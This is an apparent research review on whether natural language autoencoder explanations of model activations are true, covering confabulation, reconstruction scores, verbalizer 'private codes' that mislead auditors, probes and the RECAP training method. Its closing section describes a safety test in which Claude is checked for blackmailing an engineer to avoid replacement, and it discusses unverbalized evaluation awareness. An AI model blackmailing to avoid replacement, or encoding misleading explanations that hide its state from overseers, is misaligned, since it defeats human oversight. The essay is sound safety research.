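Lek and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving predictions and claims about hidden computation out of both confabulation measures. But this only works when the claim is worded as a prediction or a remark about computation. The couplet's explanation presented "rabbit" as the text's final token, so a judge following these rules would probably count that claim as false. Assertion risk also counts unsupported claims together with contradicted ones, and some unsupported claims may be sensible inferences, such as a guess at the writer's occupation when the text doesn't state it.

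Even some contradicted claims may reflect information in the activation. Two of the three invented names for Jonn Hart end in "-ell", and "Ellzell" shares its last four letters with "Grizzell". This could be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if the activation held a partial record of the name and the verbalizer filled in the rest.

The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. The forum post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* replaced the names, numbers and quotations in explanations with others of the same kind. On Anthropic's public NLAs, this cut FVE by 0.394, while replacing the topics and styles cut it by only 0.103. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely heavily on specifics, most of which were false in the author's own NLA. But the test replaced true and false specifics together, so it can't show how much the false ones contributed. *Train the Model, Not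 the Reader* changed specific claims one at a time on the released Qwen NLA and found that reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of them, which it treats as a lower bound. It also found that the missing specifics were largely absent from the activation.

Even if the claims were linked to the activation, they could still be false. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. "Tracy Ellzell" might help the reconstructor because it suggests an unusual surname with certain letters, but an auditor who reads it learns the wrong name. To recover the useful information, the auditor would need to know which features of a false claim the reconstructor responds to, and they can't learn that from the text.

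## Why accurate reconstruction does not show that an explanation is true

The invented names for Jonn Hart suggest that a false claim can still help the reconstructor. If mostly false explanations can produce a high FVE, an auditor can't treat FVE as evidence of accuracy. Zhang and Turner tested whether they can by training NLAs from deliberately bad starting explanations and comparing these NLAs with a normal one.

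### Retraining an NLA from altered explanations

Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's released code and Qwen2.5-7B. They changed only the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start and kept the reinforcement-learning stage the same. They trained on 20,000 web documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000, which they think is why their normal NLA reached an FVE of 0.70 rather than 0.75.

In one version, every summary ended with a sentence inspired by the Roman senator Cato: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Qwen almost certainly holds no such view, so if the trained verbalizer had kept the sentence, it would have attributed to Qwen an opinion that came entirely from the warm start. The verbalizer added the sentence to every explanation at first, but reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. Zhang and Turner point out that the verbalizer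 has only 150 tokens. A sentence that is the same for every activation uses some of them without helping the reconstructor.

In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list in the text to Carthage's merchant networks. The Carthage content should be harder to remove here because it shares a sentence with useful content. Still, only 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 did, and neither expressed fondness for the city (one referred to Carthage College).

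Reinforcement learning can remove content that doesn't help reconstruction, despite the penalty for moving away from the style of the warm start. But false content that varies with the text might help reconstruction. Zhang and Turner tested this in their third version, where Claude had to write statements that were related to the text but entirely false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from fishing villages in 14th-century Portugal. Claude did not manage to make everything false, and it almost always quoted the end of the text correctly.

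| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor reads Claude's summaries, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the whole NLA, after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is objectively true of the text. They avoid the word "true" because they have no ground truth for what Qwen was computing.

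The false-start NLA reached almost the same FVE as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The remaining gap of 0.02 may not mean much, since a new run of the normal recipe in a quick follow-up reached only about 0.67. Reinforcement learning made the false-start explanations very slightly more plausible, but it reduced the plausibility of the normal ones from 21% to 7.6%. That fall fits what Lek and colleagues found in their reruns, where confabulation rose along with FVE.

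The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read explanations of 1,000 texts that were not in the training data. It split each explanation into claims and scored each from 0 (fully false) to 1 (fully true). Its instructions were to be lenient with partial credit, give nonsense a zero, and skip any claim whose truth it could not determine. The low scores are therefore unlikely to be the result of an overly strict judge.

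How the judge split the explanations into claims may matter more. The prompt suggested one or two claims per sentence, so a single claim could mix correct and incorrect content. One test passage, about exercise equipment, broke off mid-word at "exer". The false-start explanation identified this fragment correctly, but in sentences that also contained invented phrases. If the judge gave such sentences little or no credit, the explanations may have contained more correct information than a score of 0.7% suggests.

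The experiment also doesn't show that accuracy is useless for reconstruction. Both NLAs made mostly false claims, so the experiment compares a low rate of true claims with an extremely low one. Before reinforcement learning, the reconstructor did much better with Claude's accurate summaries than with its false ones. The NLA that started from false summaries closed most of that gap only once its verbalizer and reconstructor trained together.

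Zhang and Turner tested one small, fairly old model on a small dataset, apparently with a single run of each version. A larger model may behave differently. They note that the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE (0.61) than theirs but made far more accurate claims. FVE values from different models are not strictly comparable, because each depends on how much that model's activations vary. Still, the comparison is another reason not to choose between two NLAs by their FVE.

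### The paragraph about the last token

Mostly false explanations may reconstruct activations because a small part of each one is usually right. An analysis of 40,000 explanations from the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B supports this. Half the explanations were for tokens in ordinary documents and half for tokens in chats. Nearly all the explanations the analyst read had the same three parts: a description of the type of document, a quotation from the nearby text with a comment on it, and a description of the last token.

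The analyst deleted parts of the explanations and passed the rest to the reconstructor. Removing the paragraph about the last token greatly increased the error. Removing the other two paragraphs together increased it only slightly, even though they contain most of the claims about subject, setting and tone that an auditor would want to read.

The format probably comes from the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude to end each summary with a feature describing the very end of the text, and the verbalizer learned to do the same. The reconstructor's reliance on that paragraph also makes sense, because an activation at a word like "rhythmic" is probably mostly about rhythm, whatever else the document contains. A space or a comma reveals much less about the activation. In the same analysis, activations at spaces and punctuation marks were hard to reconstruct, while those at full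 words were easy.

Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only the last paragraph of each of Claude's summaries. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, close to the full version's 0.70. An NLA can therefore get nearly all of its FVE without starting from descriptions of the wider text. This doesn't show that the token alone is enough, because the last paragraph often contains more than the token's identity, such as guesses about the next words.

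The quick follow-up found the same pattern with a very different starting format. Its warm start trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. A reconstructor that received the exact quotation reached an FVE of 0.81, but the verbalizer quoted very poorly, and the two together reached only 0.19. After reinforcement learning they reached 0.67, the same as the new normal run. By then the verbalizer was writing invented passages that resembled the source. For a text in which a web development company warned a television network that a rival was cheating it, the verbalizer wrote about a customer looking for a new web developer. The topic was roughly right and the final word was correct, but nearly all the details were wrong.

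An auditor can already see the last token in the transcript, so an FVE that depends heavily on it is weak evidence about the rest of the explanation. A reconstructor that receives only the last token would be a useful baseline. If it reached an FVE of 0.5 and the full NLA reached 0.7, only the difference of 0.2 would reflect anything the explanation adds. The added claims could still be false, since false claims related to the text can also improve reconstruction.

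### Identifying an activation and telling a true description from a false one

Another common test of an NLA is retrieval, which checks whether an explanation leads back to the right activation among many. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) tests a similar method and reports that the nearest match was the right one for 95.7% of activations in a pool of 1,000. Chalnev treats this as a sanity check that the cycle from activation to text and back works, not as evidence that the descriptions are good. To pass, an explanation only has to be closer to its own activation than to 999 others, most of which probably come from texts on unrelated subjects.

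Denamganaï separates this task, which he calls identification, from discrimination, which means telling true and false descriptions of the same activation apart. An auditor needs discrimination. When auditors read in an explanation that a user asked about trademark law, they already know which activation it describes and want to know whether the claim is true. NLA training never includes discrimination, because it compares each reconstruction with only one target activation.

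To measure both abilities, Denamganaï used the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from real chatbot conversations. The NLA's own reconstructor stood in for the auditor. It turned each candidate description $c$ into an activation, and the description's score was the cosine of the angle between that and the real activation $h$:

$$s(c) = \cos\big(AR(c),\, h\big)$$

This arrangement should favour the NLA, because a human auditor can't compare a description directly with the activation and did not train alongside the verbalizer. The identification test compared the correct explanation for each of 40 conversations with eight explanations of other conversations. The correct explanation scored higher in all 320 comparisons.

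To test discrimination, a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B edited the correct explanation so that one claim became false. In one conversation, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" and left the explanation's eight other claims intact. Some edits only swapped in a synonym, so a judge model checked whether the meaning had changed. It confirmed only 48% of the one-claim edits. Against the confirmed edits, the original explanation won 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%.

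The geometry explains why one false word matters so little. The reconstruction of an original explanation is typically about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one word moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, and almost at right angles to the existing error. For a movement exactly at right angles, the new error $\theta'$ follows from

$$\cos\theta' = \cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ$$

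which gives about 22.06 degrees. The measured increase for the false rivals was also 0.06 degrees on average. Using another conversation's explanation increased the error by almost 24 degrees, which is why identification was so easy.

Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the reconstruction error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as a false claim did. The reconstructor was therefore far more sensitive to how much the wording changed than to whether the change made the explanation false. Unfamiliar wording from an outside model is unlikely to explain why the reconstructor distinguished true from false explanations so poorly, because even full rewrites by that model barely changed the reconstruction.

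### What 35 conversations can show

The 60.2% is an average over 35 conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$0.602 \pm 1.96 \times 0.067 = 0.602 \pm 0.131$$

or 47% to 73%. Denamganaï resampled the conversations and got nearly the same interval, 47.1% to 72.8%.

The interval includes both 50%, which is chance, and 70%, so the result doesn't establish whether the reconstructor can tell true from false at all. It does make reliable discrimination, such as a rate of 90%, very unlikely for this NLA and this type of edit. If the true rate is about 60% and conversations vary as much as these did, a study would need roughly 120 conversations to have an 80% probability of distinguishing that rate from chance.

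Other comparisons suggest a weak but real signal. Denamganaï also replaced single words mechanically, without making sure that the claim became false, and the original explanation beat the edited one between 48% and 51% of the time. He had predicted that fluent false rivals would be harder to reject than these mechanical edits, but they were somewhat easier. In the three direct comparisons, the differences were 10 to 15 points, with p-values of 0.048, 0.075 and 0.096, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

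The experiment also depends on the assumption that the NLA's own explanation is true and that only the edit makes it false. But Lek and colleagues assessed claims from the released Qwen NLA against the source text and found that more than nine in ten failed. If a claim was already false, the edit replaced one false claim with another, and even a perfect test of truth would not rate the original higher.

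This could lower the score a lot. Suppose that only a fifth of the edited claims were originally true. A reconstructor that always ranked those above their rivals and was at chance on the rest would score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. The actual share of true claims is unknown, and the conversations here differ from the short texts that Lek and colleagues used. But a low score could mean that few of the original claims were true, not just that the reconstructor failed to rank true claims above their rivals. Checking each original claim against the conversation before editing it would distinguish these two causes.

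The cosine may also be a poor way to use the reconstructor's output. In a different test, a small classifier trained on that output separated original explanations from superficially altered ones 90% of the time, compared with 53% for the cosine. Denamganaï has not yet tried the classifier on the false rivals. If it worked there, the reconstructions would contain information about truth that the usual score does not capture. FVE for activations of length one would still be a poor check on single claims, because it uses the same angle as the cosine.

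### Enough to identify an activation, but not necessarily a correct description

Šekrst and Geld make an argument that does not depend on any one experiment. They hold that reconstruction tests only whether an explanation is enough to recover the activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does in the model.

Their example is an explanation with two parts. One part lists apologetic words, such as "sorry", that activate the state, and the other describes the state as the model's choice to break bad news gently. The first part identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part characterizes the state's role, and the reconstruction might be just as good without it. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.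 An intervention could distinguish the two accounts of the state's role, because they predict different behaviour when a researcher alters the state.

One objection is that the way an explanation characterizes an activation does affect the reconstruction. In the carrot couplet, editing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation let the researchers change the model's rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that the reconstructor only mapped the new word to a different region of activation space. The evidence that the state affected the rhyme came from steering the model and reading its output, not from the reconstruction score.

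This reply seems right, but it shows only what could happen. A reconstruction score can't establish that a characterization is true, because a false one with similar effects on the reconstructor would score equally well. It doesn't follow that characterizations are usually false or that true ones have no advantage. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims about the source text, removing true ones harmed reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. Neither that test nor Denamganaï's covered claims about what an activation does, so how often reconstruction favours a true characterization remains an open empirical question.

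Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could also fairly answer that they never claimed accurate reconstruction shows an explanation is true. They state this limit of the training objective openly, and in their case studies they treat explanations as hypotheses to confirm with other methods. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge this. They object more to Anthropic's public announcement, which described NLAs as turning Claude's thoughts into text, and to news coverage that went further.

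In one case study, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The explanations repeatedly referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian. Across five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the explanations persistently mentioned the relevant language and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. This pattern led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language, and they found such data. They did not use the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to confirm the hypothesis, and the finding would stand even if many other details in the explanations were wrong.

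This kind of confirmation is easiest to get for ordinary behaviour. Researchers could search the training data for mismatched languages, but they have no known answer to compare against when a production model has a concealed goal. Šekrst and Geld argue that the advice to verify explanations by other means is therefore hardest to follow in the cases that matter most for safety, including when a model internally represents that it may be in a test but its output does not mention this.

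An auditor could report the identifying and characterizing parts of an explanation separately, and mark every characterization as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. The reconstructor can make this testing less work. The auditor edits the characterization and sees whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score gives that claim no support. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the carrot couplet, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. A successful result would still need careful interpretation, because several accounts of the same state can predict the same change in behaviour.

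## Single false claims: flipping them and checking an independent probe

Editing one claim and rerunning the reconstructor takes little compute, so an auditor can do it for every claim in an explanation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto did this for 1,517 claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Dingeto then repeated the test on small models that read only computer-generated stories, where every fact is known in advance.

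### Measuring whether the reconstruction depends on a claim

Dingeto starts from a reconstruction score with a mismatched control built in. The "floor" is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from other texts, and the score measures how far a reconstruction rises above it:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then changes a single claim $c$ to a false alternative, leaving the rest of the explanation $z$ alone. The claim's grounding is the resulting fall in the score:

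$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

where $z_{\neg c}$ is the edited explanation. A claim counts as grounded if the fall is larger than a chosen threshold.

Suppose the floor is 0.20 and an explanation that mentions Dallas has a cosine of 0.84, for a score of (0.84 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.80. Changing "Dallas" to "Denver" lowers the cosine to 0.784 and the score to 0.73. The grounding is the difference between the scores, 0.07, so the claim is grounded at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.10.

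A claim is grounded if the reconstructor depends on it, but this doesn't show that the claim is true or that the audited model uses the information. A claim can therefore be grounded or ungrounded, and either true or false, and one of the synthetic stories illustrates these four cases. In the story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. Dingeto took the activation at that point, before Mia juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's explanation put Mia at a market with a mirror and had her later paint and find a shell. It scored 0.94, although four of its five claims were false.

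| Case | Claim | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded and true | The character is Mia (from a model retrained to be easier to read) | 0.33 |
| Grounded and false | Mia is at a market | 0.10 |
| Ungrounded and true | The character is Mia (from the ordinary model) | 0.01 |
| Ungrounded and false | Mia finds a shell | 0.00 |

An auditor wants claims that are grounded and true. A claim that is true but ungrounded may be a lucky guess, or the rest of the explanation may already be enough for the reconstructor. The reconstruction score isn't evidence for such a claim, though the source text might be. An ungrounded false claim doesn't lower the reconstruction score, so training doesn't push the verbalizer to drop it. The claim about a market is the most troubling case, because the story has no market, yet the reconstructor relies on the claim to recover the story's activation.

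The test only works if each edit changes one claim and nothing else. Dingeto tried two models as editors. One made valid edits only 68.4% of the time. Its usual mistake was to also rewrite nearby text, which inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold. The other, Gemma-4-12B, made valid edits 99.3% of the time, so Dingeto used it for the audit of the released NLA.

### About 2% of specific claims in a released NLA

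On ordinary web text, the released NLA's explanations had a reconstruction score of 0.84. Hardly any of their specific claims were grounded.

| Threshold | Grounded claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2% to 5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5% to 2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0% to 2.2% |

At the middle threshold, this is about 32 of the 1,517 claims. A language model chose the most salient specific claims for the audit, so the figures don't cover broad themes.

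To see what the score does depend on, Dingeto altered whole explanations.

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask the function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

Dingeto concludes that the score reflects the gist of the text. The small loss from paraphrasing fits the rewording tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran on Claude. But masking every content word removes both the gist and the specifics, so that result doesn't show which of them the score reflects. The table and the single-claim edits together support the gist reading, because they show that reconstruction depends on the content words as a group but usually not on any particular detail.

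### Why 2% is a lower bound

The flip test misses some claims that do reflect the activation. To check its sensitivity, Dingeto took a topic the activation was known to encode, added candidate topics to the explanation and ranked them by reconstruction score. This recovered the right topic only 28% of the time. If the flip test were equally sensitive, dividing the measured shares of grounded claims by 0.28 would give about 6% to 15%. This estimate is rough, because ranking added topics is a different procedure and specific facts may be harder to detect than topics, but it suggests that most of the specific claims would remain ungrounded under a better test.

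Testing one claim at a time also misses small contributions that add up. If ten details each contributed 0.015 to the score, none would pass the lowest threshold, but together they might account for 0.15. The reconstructor may depend very little on any one detail but use them collectively. This could explain why replacing all the names, numbers and quotations at once caused a large loss of FVE in the forum post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*.

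The audit by Lek and colleagues suggests that many of the claims were probably false before anyone edited them. In a related test by Dingeto, about 75% of the claims in randomly sampled explanations were false. The 2% therefore doesn't measure how often the reconstructor would detect that a true claim had been falsified. Separate grounding rates for true and false claims would show that.

Dingeto tried two ways of fixing the problem by rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. One used reinforcement learning with a grounding score for each clause. Both methods improved the score they trained on, but the separate audit of individual claims barely changed, with 2.5% and 2.0% of claims grounded at the middle threshold, compared with 2.1% before. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

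Choosing the best of several explanations didn't help much either. When an outside judge of truth chose among five sampled explanations for each activation, the share of false claims fell from 74.7% to 68.8%. Mostly true explanations were too rare among the samples for the judge to find them.

### Details missing from the activation

A verbalizer can only report a detail reliably if the activation contains it. Dingeto fitted linear probes to Qwen's activations to test what information they contained. At single positions, the probes' accuracy, corrected for chance, was about 18% for gist and 6% for specific facts. Accuracy for specific facts stayed at 6% across layers 16 to 27 and at every position tested.

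Dingeto calls this kind of missing content a storage gap. Such gaps can occur because a language model doesn't have to copy a whole document into every activation. When a name from an earlier paragraph becomes relevant, the model can use attention to fetch it from the earlier position. Denamganaï points out that information fetched this way can affect later behaviour without passing through the one activation an NLA reads.

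Linear probes can miss content, so Dingeto also read activations through the model's own output layer, which turns them into scores for possible next tokens. This test used 316 false claims whose correct answer was a single token. At the layer the NLA reads, the correct token was among the top 50 candidates in 0.6% of cases. By layer 27 this rose to 10.1%, while a trained probe stayed at around 5% to 6%. Some of the missing details therefore appear later in the network, perhaps because the model is about to use them, but neither method found most of them at any layer.

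The probe study also shows how a mismatched control can go wrong. Dingeto first tested each probe on the activation in the next row of the dataset, expecting accuracy to drop to chance. Accuracy was still 16.3% above chance, because neighbouring rows often came from the same document and shared details. It fell to chance when each row was paired with a row half a dataset away. An auditor who scores explanations against deliberately mismatched text should check that the text comes from a different document.

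### Private codes in synthetic stories

With real documents, it is hard to tell whether the activation lacks a detail or the verbalizer fails to report it. Dingeto therefore trained small language models from scratch on stories built from a template. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, chosen from lists of 8 to 20 words. The activation is taken at a fixed point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so it can't contain the last two. The name appears again later, so keeping it helps the model predict the text. The place and object never reappear, and they fade from the activation. Dingeto used a second template, about a customer in a marketplace, to test whether the results depend on the details of the first.

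NLAs for these models had reconstruction scores of 0.71 to 0.86. Their explanations included confident claims about all five facts, even the two that the model had not read yet. In all five training runs, the NLAs also developed what Dingeto calls private codes, which are false statements that the reconstructor relies on because they took on a special meaning for the pair during training.

Such a code could start by accident. Suppose the verbalizer writes "market" whenever the activation indicates a forest. The reconstructor trains on these explanations, so it learns to turn "market" into the activation for a forest story. The verbalizer then gets a high reward for writing "market", and writing "forest" might even lower it. The code helps reconstruction, but it misleads anyone reading the explanation about where the story is set.

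Codes can also use facts that the activation can't contain. In the explanation about Mia, the claim that she goes on to paint had a grounding of 0.14, higher than that of the claims about the market or the mirror, even though the story had not yet mentioned any activity. The word "paint" must have stood for some other information about the activation.

To detect codes, Dingeto compared how often claims about a given fact were grounded with how often they were true. For facts with codes, the grounded share exceeded the true share by 30 to 80 percentage points. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the pair's explanations and so should not decode "market" as a forest. The grounded share of claims about these facts fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so a weaker reconstructor is unlikely to explain the drop.

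The evidence on codes in released NLAs is less direct. Rewording tests don't rule out codes, because a paraphrase keeps the false content. Denamganaï found that shuffling the words of explanations did about seven times as much damage as paraphrasing them. The released pair may therefore have some convention about word order, although shuffling also destroys ordinary meaning.

The flip test gives a better reason to doubt that the released Qwen NLA relies heavily on such codes. A code carried by a single specific claim would make that claim grounded, and the test found very few grounded claims. It could still miss codes spread over several claims. Denamganaï also describes an experiment by Audrey Anurin that resembles the reconstructor swap. One model's reconstructor could still use explanations from another model's verbalizer, but with a loss equivalent to undoing roughly 20% to 60% of the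 gains from reinforcement learning. Part of that loss could come from private conventions and part from ordinary differences between the two models, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

### Content that a probe can read and the verbalizer gets wrong

The synthetic models also have a readout gap, where the activation contains a fact but the verbalizer doesn't report it. In the marketplace stories, Dingeto's probes read some facts with 55% to 72% accuracy, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. Bersia and Gaintseva found a similar gap in activation oracles that failed to name a hidden word that a probe could identify from the oracles' own activations.

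A better verbalizer or a probe for the fact in question might help with a readout gap. With a storage gap, no method can recover the fact from that activation, so the auditor has to look at another layer or position, or train the audited model differently. When an explanation gets a detail wrong, the auditor can't tell from the text alone which gap is responsible.

### Training the audited model to stay readable

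Dingeto proposes changing the audited model itself. The method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), adds small linear classifiers, called heads, to one of the model's layers during training. Each head has to predict a fact that the researchers have chosen in advance, and the model's training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$$

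where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$ is the heads' prediction error, and $w$ sets how much the heads matter. The model can lower the second term by storing the chosen facts in a form that a linear classifier can read.

The facts have to come from outside the model. Dingeto also trained the model to make its activations resemble their own reconstructions, a plausible way to make them easier to explain. This erased content that probes had been able to read, because the easiest way to match a reconstruction is to drop whatever it leaves out. The model predicted text no worse than before, so an ordinary performance check would not have revealed the loss.

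In the synthetic stories, RECAP made the chosen facts fully readable while raising the model's text-prediction loss by 0.001 nats. New verbalizers trained on these models were correct about the chosen facts almost every time, and none of the five runs produced private codes. Dingeto measured readability with newly fitted probes, never with the heads, because training could produce conventions specific to a model and its heads.

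This precaution mattered on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. The heads predicted which words from a chosen list had appeared in the last 64 tokens. With 512 words on the list, the first version got a low loss by always predicting that every word was absent, and new probes could read nothing. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed the problem.

| | Ordinary training | RECAP with 64 words |
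|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a new probe for whether a chosen word is present | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Share of the verbalizer's stated words that were true | 0–6% | 44–46% |

The model's loss increased by 0.010 nats, with an interval that includes zero. This is about a 1% increase in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For 512 words, the loss increased by between 0.14 and 0.20 nats.

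The verbalizer improved a lot, but more than half of the words it stated were still wrong. A probe that found the same share of the words actually present was right about 80% of the time. Dingeto tried a larger verbalizer, a direct reward for truth and several other changes, but none closed the gap. The verbalizer also still made grounded but false claims: the grounded share exceeded the true share by 33 percentage points, compared with 42 in the ordinary model. RECAP largely closed the storage gap in Pythia, but a readout gap remained.

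### Checking claims with a probe

If a probe reads the chosen facts better than the verbalizer reports them, an auditor can use the probe to check the verbalizer. In the synthetic stories, Dingeto flagged a claim whenever a probe was more than 90% confident of a different answer. On an ordinary model, every flag was correct, but the probe caught only 27 of the 733 false claims about facts the model had already read. Most of those facts had become too weak in the activations for the probe to be confident. On the RECAP model, the verbalizer made no false claims of this kind, and the share of claims the probe could judge rose from 37% to 100%.

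Pythia gives a more realistic test because its verbalizer still makes many mistakes. The probe's scores separated true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.965 on the RECAP model, compared with 0.823 on the ordinary one. At the threshold Dingeto chose, the probe flagged 93% of the false claims, and 87% of its flags were correct. The probe also remained accurate when Dingeto altered explanations to get a high reconstruction score.

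The 0.823 result is encouraging for auditors who can't retrain a model, because they could use a probe fitted to ordinary activations to decide which claims to investigate first. But the probe's ranking would be too unreliable to determine whether any single claim is true.

RECAP itself has much narrower uses, because it requires retraining the model and its benefit fades when training continues without the heads. On Pythia, most of the benefit was gone after 250 steps of further fine-tuning, although using the heads on every tenth step preserved much of it. Probes can also stop working as the model trains. In the synthetic models, an old probe's accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, even though the activations still contained the information. A linear correction fitted on paired activations from the old and new models restored the probe's accuracy without new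 labels.

Dingeto tested RECAP only on very small models, and many of the results come from a single training run. The method also protects only the content that researchers choose in advance. For words outside the chosen list, the probe worked no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one. A fact that is easy to read from the activations may also have no effect on behaviour. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed.

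An auditor also wouldn't need a probe to catch false claims about the facts chosen for these experiments, because anyone with the transcript can easily see whether a word appeared in the last 64 tokens. A probe would be more valuable for facts that the text doesn't reveal, but RECAP needs correct answers to train its heads. Researchers have those answers for a secret they planted, but not for a production model's beliefs.

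## Claude Opus 4.6: checking claims about what the model believes

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to replace it and that Kyle is having an affair. The test checks whether Claude will blackmail Kyle to avoid being replaced. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an NLA explanation from this run containing the line "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

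Anthropic wrote the scenario, and anyone can read the transcript and judge whether it looks artificial. But neither fact shows whether Opus 4.6 suspected that the scenario was constructed. If an explanation claimed that it did, a judge checking the claim against the source text would have to label it unsupported, even if it were true.

A model's written remarks are a poor check on claims about whether it suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When the testers asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned a test in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

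Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that asking the model afterwards also has problems, because a model rereading the whole transcript may notice clues it missed the first time, and a deceptive model may lie. They instead changed conditions that should make Opus 4.6 more or less likely to suspect it was being tested, and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly.

### Fifty tokens per transcript

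For each transcript, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out tool calls, and generated an explanation for each. A grader model labelled every explanation, and the researchers counted a transcript as aware if any of its 50 explanations was labelled as showing evaluation awareness. A separate grader checked the text Opus 4.6 had written for evaluation awareness.

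The hard part was distinguishing a reference to a test from a description of the task. For the coding benchmark SWE-bench, "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as aware, but "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

This agreement shows that the grader applied the researchers' definition well, but the definition may not identify a belief that one is being tested. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as aware. A tutor helping a student revise could have the same thought without suspecting that anyone was testing the tutor.

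### Evaluations, steering and realistic rewrites

The first manipulation compared sixteen evaluations with ordinary use. The rule flagged two of 50 internal transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat as an approximate noise floor. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of the sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of destructive coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% for ordinary claude.ai conversations.

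The noise floor is uncertain because it comes from only 50 transcripts. The 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 50 is about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate of 6% on an evaluation would not clearly differ from Claude Code's rate. The 26% rate on SWE-bench Verified is much harder to attribute to noise.

For the second manipulation, the researchers subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested. NLA-measured awareness rose when they added this difference to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it, on all six evaluations they tried. The effect appeared even on knowledge tests where Opus 4.6 never wrote about being tested.

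However, the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbalizer received activations that contained a direction built from a prompt about testing. Some of the increase may occur only because the verbalizer can read that direction.

In the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic and left the system prompts unchanged. For example, one GPQA question listed four compounds as options A to D. In the rewritten version, a user who had just made a compound in the lab asked which of the four it was. NLA-measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven evaluations, but several differences were within the noise, and some rates were already too low to fall much.

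### What the any-of-50 rule does to error rates

One mistaken explanation is enough to flag a transcript, so even a very low error rate adds up. If each explanation has a probability $p$ of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the probability of flagging a transcript by mistake is

$$P(\text{flagged}) = 1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

With $p$ = 0.1%, this is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. With 200 tokens per transcript instead of 50, it would be about 18%. Two audits of the same model can therefore report very different rates just because they sampled different numbers of tokens per transcript.

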